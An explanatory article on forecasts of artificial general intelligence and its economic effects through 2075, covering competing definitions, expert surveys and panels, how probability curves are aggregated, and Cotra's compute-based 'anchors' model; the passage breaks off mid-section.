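# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence and its economic effects between 2050 and 2075

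## What a forecast of AGI for mid-century claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all economically useful cognitive work. Attempts to predict when it will arrive go back at least to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Later forecasts have come from surveys, projections of computing power and forecasting panels, and until recently a good share of them put AGI around the middle of this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports that many forecasts have moved earlier over the past five years. Language models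 wrote most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it.

Two forecasters who both give 2050 as the date for AGI may be predicting very different things. They may have different machines in mind, or they may be dating different stages in the same machine's development or use. One may mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving by then, while the other means that it is nearly certain. Either may also be assuming that nothing goes badly wrong before then.

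### AGI, HLMI, FAOL and transformative AI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in practically any operation. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001, and it became the title of a book. Researchers have since used quite different measures of AGI.

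Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), ranks AI performance against that of skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) borrow from intelligence testing instead. They define AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten abilities worth 10% each, so that 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They add that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, so growth rates cannot be read directly from it.

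The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an economic definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. That is a much higher bar than "Competent", so a forecaster with one fixed view of the technology could give dates decades apart for the two.

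Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Definitions based on psychometric profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it, and the result under the economic definitions was undetermined because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it tests it. Better systems would not remove the underlying problem, because the definitions measure different things.

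Surveys of researchers mostly avoid the word AGI and ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term with two meanings. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey to date, sets a far higher bar by requiring unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, this includes physical work such as wiring a house, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out.

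Grace and colleagues also asked about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. This gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, and the researchers do not know what explains it.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences. Sarma and colleagues credit the term to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A system could meet every other definition above but not this one if people were slow to use it or if the economy hit some other limit.

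### Feasible, deployed, felt in the economy

A capability first exists probably inside the company that developed it. Firms later build it into products and daily work, and later still it shows up in productivity, employment and output. A newspaper can call any of these stages "AGI" and give it a single year.

Most technical forecasts are about the earliest of these events. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and they defined an individual task in their questionnaire as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, gives a good reason to keep deployment out of the definition, which is that law, ethics and safety concerns can hold back a system that is technically able to do the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition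 sits partway between existence and use, because it requires a product on sale and caps its cost.

Even specialists confuse feasibility with deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although that question also asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread it the same way.

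The lag between AGI and its economic effects may be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. If AGI first runs in a laboratory in 2045, a similar lag would mean the gains appear in productivity statistics between 2065 and 2085, while a five-year lag would mean they appear in 2050. So a forecast of AGI for mid-century is not enough to determine whether its economic effects would come before or after 2075.

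Electrification may not be the right comparison. Factories had to install motors and wiring, whereas a cloud service is available to its users at once, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But much of the delay in electrification came from organisations, and a forecaster who expects AI to spread quickly should explain why organisations would now adapt faster.

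### Reading a probability spread over years

A forecast of AGI's arrival can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each future year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. The *median arrival year* is where it crosses 50%. The *quartiles* are the years where it crosses 25% and 75%, and half the probability lies between them. If the forecaster thinks that AGI may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%. If it levels off below 50%, there is no median year.

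Müller and Bostrom's headline result, from a survey of 2012 and 2013, was an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. It is tempting to shorten "50% by 2050 and 90% by 2075" to "AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2075". Subtraction shows what is wrong with that:

- before 2050: 50%
- from 2050 to 2075: 90% − 50% = 40%
- after 2075, or never: 10%

Under this forecast, AGI has a less than 50% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2075. The most likely outcome is that it arrives before 2050, rather than during that period or after it.

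An old forecast also needs adjusting for the years that have passed. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median dates for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. If HLMI had not arrived by 2022, the chance of it arriving by 2040 drops from 50% to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall between 2022 and 2040. This adjustment does not account for what AI systems have learned to do since the survey.

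The forecast date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Müller and Bostrom's overall median for the 50% mark was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none in the past, and a few very late answers raise a mean much more than a median. Müller and Bostrom also left out everyone who ticked "never", who made up 4.1% of respondents at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. Counting "never" as later than any date could only make the published years later, and might move the 2075 figure considerably.

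Grace and colleagues instead collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. They fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve often used for waiting times) to each set, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%. Their "50% by 2047" therefore describes the average curve and does not imply that half of the respondents named a year before 2047. Because a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, the method also cannot assign any probability to "never".

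### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many published dates are *conditional*: they hold only if some stated assumption turns out true. Getting from a conditional forecast to a plain one takes three numbers. Write C for the condition, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(by year t) = P(C) × P(by t | C) + P(not C) × P(by t | not C)

In words, the forecaster weighs the chance of arrival in each kind of world by the chance of being in that world.

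One common condition is arrival before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%. *If* it happens, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. In this case the second half of the formula vanishes, since in a world without AGI before 2100 the chance of AGI by 2050 is zero. What remains is:

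- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional curve crosses 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, although "2050" is the figure that travels. (The sum is rough. It multiplies the median answer to one question by the median answer to another, and no single expert need hold both.)

The other condition is that nothing major interrupts science. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their surveys therefore provide P(by t | C) but neither of the other two numbers, so anyone turning "50% by 2047" into an unconditional forecast must add their own view about wars, disasters and halts. Grace and colleagues gave the instruction for HLMI but not for FAOL, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two dates.

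Economic forecasts can also be conditional. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect American growth to rise to around 4% a year in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Without that probability, the 4% figure could be mistaken for a prediction of what will happen.

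### What a growth rate does over 49 years

Economic forecasts usually give yearly growth rates. Because growth compounds, small differences between these rates lead to large differences in output over several decades. After n years of growth at rate g, output has multiplied by (1 + g)ⁿ, where n is 49 for the period from 2026 to 2075.

| Yearly growth | Output in 2075 (2026 = 1) | Time to double | What the rate stands for |
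|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.3 | 41 years | Long-run US baseline of official and private forecasters |
| 2.5% | 3.4 | 28 years | Median US forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey |
| 4% | 6.8 | 18 years | Experts' US forecast if AI progress is rapid |
| 30% | 380,000 | 2.6 years | "Explosive" growth of world output |

Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, so any figure for 2075 is an extrapolation. None of their respondents said that a growth rate would hold for half a century. If the rates did hold, growth of 2.5% a year instead of 1.7% would make little difference in any one year, but it would make the economy almost 50% larger by 2075.

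The bottom row assumes the tenfold acceleration in growth that often defines transformative AI. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year (the OECD (2025) projected 2.9% for 2026), so a tenfold acceleration means roughly 30%. Growth at that rate for the full 49 years gives a figure that is hard to interpret, and the result depends mostly on when the acceleration starts. If the world grew at 3% until 2065 and at 30% for the next ten years, output in 2075 would be about 44 times today's. That would still be unlike anything in economic history, but the figure in the table is some 9,000 times larger.

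### The positions and what divides them

Early forecasts of AGI include those from leaders of AI companies who expect it within a few years, and from prediction markets and computing-power models that centre on the 2030s. Mid-century forecasts rest largely on surveys and expert panels, with medians near 2050. Those who expect AGI later, or never, doubt that current methods will achieve it, or take AGI to mean the automation of whole occupations.

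Views on growth vary at least as widely. At the cautious end, Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model in which AI raises American output by a total of 3.7% by 2075. At the other end are models in which AI automates research as well as production, and growth reinforces itself. Some economists fall in between and expect a modest gain of at most about one percentage point a year.

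Forecasts vary this widely because people disagree about whether computing power and algorithms will keep improving at their recent pace, how quickly firms will reorganise around what AI can do, whether the tasks left to humans will hold back everything else, and how likely a catastrophe or a deliberate halt is to cut the process short. People who agreed on when AGI would arrive could still disagree about its economic effects. When Karger and colleagues broke down the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes, most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would exist.

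## What surveys and expert panels say

Since 2011, several teams have asked people who work on AI when there will be a 50% chance that broadly human-level machines exist. The overall medians have fallen between 2040 and 2061. Respondents ranged from philosophers at a conference to thousands of researchers who had published technical papers. The surveys also defined "human-level" differently, from being able to carry out most human professions to being able to do every task that people do.

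Agreement of this kind is better evidence than a single researcher's guess, because a median over hundreds of guesses cancels out many individual errors if those errors are independent. Sarma and colleagues also count AI researchers' first-hand knowledge of what has and hasn't worked as a strength of such surveys. But researchers read the same papers and news, so they can all be wrong in the same way, and Grace and colleagues point out that experts in AI research may lack general forecasting skill. A more awkward problem is that the median moved into the next century when the same team asked about occupations instead of tasks.

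### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Respondents to earlier polls disagreed about the date. In Michie's poll, 17% expected adult-level machine intelligence in 20 years and 25% in more than 50. In 2006, 123 participants at a Dartmouth College conference voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence; 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence requires far more than competence at work, which may explain the pessimism. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave a median estimate of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

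Müller and Bostrom, who collected these older results, thought the samples too small and too specialised. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups, using their mild definition of HLMI, which covers only most human professions. These are the median years each group gave:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
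| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, so they strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. People who attend such conferences tend to believe that general AI is the right goal for the field, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Their agreement is more persuasive than the overall median, because the philosophers were often critical of claims that progress would be easy, and the most-cited authors did mostly technical work. But only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, which is a small sample of the field's leaders, and nine in ten of the Greek researchers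 did not reply.

The published medians exclude the 28 respondents who ticked "never" when asked by what year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 90% likely to exist. These respondents did not necessarily think HLMI was impossible, because someone who gave it at most an 80% chance of ever existing would also have had to tick "never".

The 28 respondents who answered "never" at the 90% mark can be counted as later than any named year. Of the 142 who named a year, half named 2075 or earlier, which is about 71 people, or 42% of all 170. The median for the full group is therefore later than 2075, at about the 60th percentile of the 142 named years. A lognormal curve that matches the published median of 2075 and mean of 2183 puts that percentile at around 2100, but a few very late answers raise the mean, so the true figure could easily be in the 2080s or 2090s. Only seven people answered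 "never" at the 50% mark, and the same method moves that median from 2040 to about 2042. The survey therefore supports an even chance by mid-century much better than a 90% chance by 2075.

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, to get them thinking about what it would involve. Nearly 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% later said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Some of the 18% may have read the option differently, or ticked it in protest at the question. Either way, a date from someone who ticked it deserves little weight.

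### Four rounds of one survey

Grace and colleagues list nine surveys of AI experts between 2009 and 2019, the last by Zhang and colleagues. The teams asked different people different questions, so it is hard to tell from the list whether opinion has changed. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI partly avoids this problem by asking authors at leading AI venues nearly the same questions each time. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey since 2016 and reports the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

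| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For 2022, Grace (2022) first announced an HLMI date of 2059, and the later journal paper gives 2060. Not everyone answers every question: in 2023, 1,714 people answered the one on HLMI and 774 the one on FAOL.)

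The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in the sample does not seem to explain the shift. The team invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two, but authors from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the rest. The shift was also statistically significant among respondents who answered in the same question format in both years.

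It is less clear what the researchers had learned. The team also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing website, and 32 of these questions were the same in both years. On average the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 tasks they moved later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of this contrast is arithmetic, since a person who decides that progress is 50% faster will take many years off a distant date and few off a near one. Still, a shift of one year for specific tasks, 13 for HLMI and 48 for FAOL suggests that the long-range answers reflect a general impression of the field at least as much as a list of what remains to be done.

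The 2024 figures come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, using 19,874 addresses. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026 and describe what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

A low response rate matters most if the people who reply differ from those who do not. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, though they could compare only observable characteristics. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team believes that staff of the frontier AI companies are under-represented,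 because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the sample is drawn. Including more of them would probably make the dates earlier, since the leaders of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does and their researchers may share that view.

Müller and Bostrom noted an old suspicion that AI predictions cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The AI Impacts series does not fit that pattern. The distance to HLMI was 45 years in 2016 and 18 years in the answers of December 2024, so researchers moved the date 19 years earlier, to 2042, while eight years went by. This trend does not justify taking off a few more years for the time since, because if researchers could have known in 2024 that they would move the date earlier again, they should have done so then. Still, the 2042 estimate is old, and researchers' estimates have recently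 changed quickly.

### From three answers to one curve

Researchers do not usually have a probability curve for HLMI in mind, so the format of the question can shape the answer. Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, others estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

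The two question formats gave different curves, although they should give the same one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents named a number of years, the median answer put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, where they named a probability, the median chance of HLMI was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted their curves, an even chance was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format, or 2040 and 2057, counting from 2023.

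Nobody knows which question format better reflects what researchers believe. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats, and weighting them differently would have given a different date. But the format does not explain the change since 2022, because even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than that earlier round's combined figure of 37.

The gamma distribution that Grace's team fitted to each person's three answers has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match all three and sometimes misrepresents the person's views. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (odds of several thousand to one). Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that match all three points and found that the combined result hardly changed, so the errors in individual fits seem mostly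 to cancel out.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work well, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Grace's team instead averaged the probabilities from all the individual curves for each future year, and Adamczewski took the median of those probabilities. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Both are valid summaries, but the third researcher's confidence raises the mean a lot, whereas the median would still be 10% if that researcher had said 50%.

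In the real data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, because a minority with short timelines raise the mean at early dates and a minority who expect AI to take centuries lower it at late dates. The effect is extreme for FAOL. Adamczewski's recalculated mean curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116), but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date is so late because a sizeable group of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for hundreds of years, which keeps the average below 80%. Few people can have been forecasting 2843 itself.

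The median answers and the combined curve also gave different dates in the first round, held in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists median responses of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL). The median response for a 50% chance points to 2116, whereas the combined curve reaches 50% in 2136.

Some forecasters prefer to combine forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, because it gives more weight to very confident answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply this method directly, since many fitted curves sit at practically 0 or 1 for most years, and a single 0 or 1 determines the result. When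 he capped the extreme values, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every chance below 10% were 10% and every chance above 90% were 90%. This is a strange way to treat the answers, since the team had explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% points, but it guards against overconfidence, which is a real worry in forecasts about the next century.

Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Any survey date for AGI depends on a choice like this, though people who quote the date usually don't know it.

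### Every task, or every occupation

The forecast date depends more on whether respondents are asked about HLMI or FAOL than on any of these technical choices. In all four rounds, respondents have put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. If anything, FAOL should come first, since occupations are made of tasks and some tasks belong to no occupation.

Sarma and colleagues misreport the gap as one between FAOL and machines that can carry out most human professions, which is Müller and Bostrom's much weaker definition. A long gap would be quite reasonable under that definition, but it is close to a contradiction under the one that Grace and colleagues used.

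One possible cause is the no-disruption assumption, which applied only to the HLMI question. A respondent who feared a major war might give a later date for FAOL for that reason alone. In the combined curves from 2023, the chance by 2051 is about 52% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. If both describe the same event, and that event cannot happen once science has been disrupted, the chance of no disruption is roughly 20/52, or 38%. Respondents would have to think that scientific progress will more likely than not be disrupted within three decades. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that the typical respondent does.

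The order of the questions is a better candidate for explaining the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Before asking for a FAOL date, the team asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked them to think of an existing job that would be among the last to become automatable. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question. Respondents who gave HLMI dates weren't asked these questions first and may have pictured a typical task. If this explanation is right, the FAOL date is more carefully considered and the HLMI date is too early.

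There is also evidence for the earlier date. Grace's team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median time remaining would be 19 years. That is close to the 24 years forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). But human-level performance in one subfield is a narrower goal than machines that outperform people at everything, which would not be reached until the slowest area caught up.

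If both questions aim at the same event, leaving one of them out is hard to defend. Grace admitted as much in 2022, when she described her own headline date as "biasedly" excluding the answers on FAOL. Adamczewski found that the HLMI dates have circulated far more widely than the FAOL dates, and he combined the two. With both sets of answers pooled, median aggregation and the more flexible curves, the chance of full automation becoming feasible is:

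- 20% by 2048
- 50% by 2073
- 80% by 2103

The pooled median of 2073 is 26 years later than 2047, the date usually cited from the same survey. Pooling alone does not explain the gap, because Adamczewski changed the aggregation method at the same time. He is also only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. The main objection is that 2073 may not match any respondent's forecast. Adamczewski found that the chances individuals gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%, with relatively few in between, and the median of such a group can fall where there are hardly any forecasts. Even so, the pooled curve represents what researchers told AI Impacts more fairly than the HLMI date alone, because it does not depend on choosing the question with the more exciting answer.

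Adamczewski would prefer that people not quote a median at all, and suggests giving the 20% and 80% points along with how much people disagree. The pooled respondents showed little consensus on any date. The middle half put the chance of automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%, and the chance by 2103 at anywhere from 25% to 100%.

### The LEAP panel and its AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute surveys them every month, so it can compare the same people's answers over time. The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the question about AGI in the institute's demanding economic sense.

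The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The conditional probability reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If it rises linearly between those years, the unconditional median falls in 2057 or 2058.

Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. If their answers are about as spread out as the experts', their unconditional median is around 2055. The two groups agree closely, even though superforecasters have neither the experts' professional stake in AI nor their inside knowledge of it. This is some evidence that the experts' date doesn't come from enthusiasm alone, but the evidence is weaker if the superforecasters deferred to what experts had already said in public.

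The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. Critics dislike this sort of question because it mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about opinion. The panel might argue over the definition for ten years after AGI arrived, or agree too early because of an impressive product that falls short of it. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 followed by a decade of argument should answer 2055.

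An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. It then presented the average answers as probabilities, but they are predicted vote shares and don't show how likely forecasters think each scenario is. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick the slow scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the report now follows the wording of the original question and says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

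The institute's researchers defend the method by saying that a later verdict by the panel gives a vague question a definite answer, which lets them reward accuracy. They also rely on the tendency of a large group to judge better than most of its members. Both points are reasonable, and the 2026 AGI question avoids the older fault of not asking for a probability. The remaining distortion is probably years, not decades, because the definition is strict and explicit. It most likely makes the dates a little late.

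The panel's answers are harder to reconcile with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, yet the conditional dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Taken at face value, these answers mean the panel thinks AI is more likely to matter as much as agriculture by 2040 than to outperform professionals at desk work by then. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing an average with a median, since averages give more weight to people with extreme views. Many panelists may also expect enormous effects from systems that do not meet the strict definition of AGI.

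The panel is slowly moving towards forecasting larger effects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Panelists still disagree with each other by much more than that. Sarma and colleagues report that when the institute asked in 2025 for the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts answered 81% or more and another quarter answered 30% or less.

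In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews ran a one-off poll of 103 AI researchers, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median respondent thus expected AGI within five years, two decades or more before LEAP's median. The definition accounts for a good part of the difference, since Cybernews asked only for a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and set no requirement about cost or about performing whole occupations. More than half of the researchers also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such short timelines. The poll is a poor basis for a date because it had only 103 respondents and a loose definition, but it does show that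 "AI researchers expect AGI around 2050" is no longer a safe summary unless one says what they mean by AGI.

### How much of the probability falls between 2050 and 2075

Subtracting each newer forecast's probability by 2050 from its probability by 2075 gives a rough estimate of the probability between those years. The figures below are based on linear interpolation between the known points and, for LEAP, on spreading the remaining probability evenly from 2065 to 2100.

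| Forecast | Before 2050 | 2050 to 2075 | After 2075, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (2023 answers), HLMI | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Grace and colleagues (2023 answers), FAOL | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | 40% | 26% | 34% |

None of the four forecasts gives the period from 2050 to 2075 more than a 30% chance. In the HLMI row, 2050 is almost exactly the balance point between people who expect HLMI much sooner and those who expect it much later or spread their forecasts over a very wide range of dates, and the years just after 2050 get only 12%. Some of the difference between 12% and 30% is due to method, because taking the median of the curves concentrates probability towards the middle. LEAP's 26% uses a different definition and answers collected almost three years later, so it is the better guide to current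 expert opinion on AGI in that period.

In 2023 the median respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The medians in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* were the same. The 30-year period would end in 2077 if HLMI arrived in 2047, or in 2072 if it arrived in 2042, the most recent estimate. Someone who accepts the AI Impacts dates could therefore expect HLMI before 2050 and still think it quite possible that the acceleration will come between 2050 and 2075.

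## Models that arrived at mid-century dates

In 2020 and 2021, two analysts at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published forecasts that showed their reasoning, which survey respondents rarely do. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently powerful AI and when somebody could afford it, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Tom Davidson based his forecast on how long ambitious research programmes usually take, rather than on the technology itself. He found a modest chance of AGI this century, with a very long tail after it. Both filled large gaps with personal judgement, but readers can see where they did so and substitute their own.

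### From a brain to a training requirement

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the year in which a project could obtain the computation to train a "transformative model", a single trained AI whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. The model would still have to be built after that. The forecast became famous, although Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media.

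Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave three reasons for the report's focus on computation in a 2022 guide. First, many deep-learning methods had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Second, computation is easy to measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Third, training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive, assuming that people may well find a cleverer method first.

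It is hard to know how much computation is enough. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate how much a machine would need with the algorithms of 2020. There is no single right way to compare the two, so she used six comparisons, which she called anchors. Each anchor is a probability distribution, and the table gives its median.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle value (FLOP) | Weight |
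|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, trained on quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above for networks, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
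| Neural network, long horizon | As above for networks, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | Every anchor is much too low | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the processing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's processing speed by a length of time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the estimate that Davidson also used, 30 years of brain activity comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Cotra raised the anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because the low figure implied that existing systems had a good chance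 of being transformative.

The "horizon" in the three neural network anchors is the amount of data needed during training to determine whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is measured in the time a person would take to absorb that data, which is a moment for guessing the next word in a sentence but might be years for running a company. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years. Each step up multiplies the computation by roughly 300, and she considered the right horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

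With a requirement in hand, Cotra projected what the biggest projects could afford:

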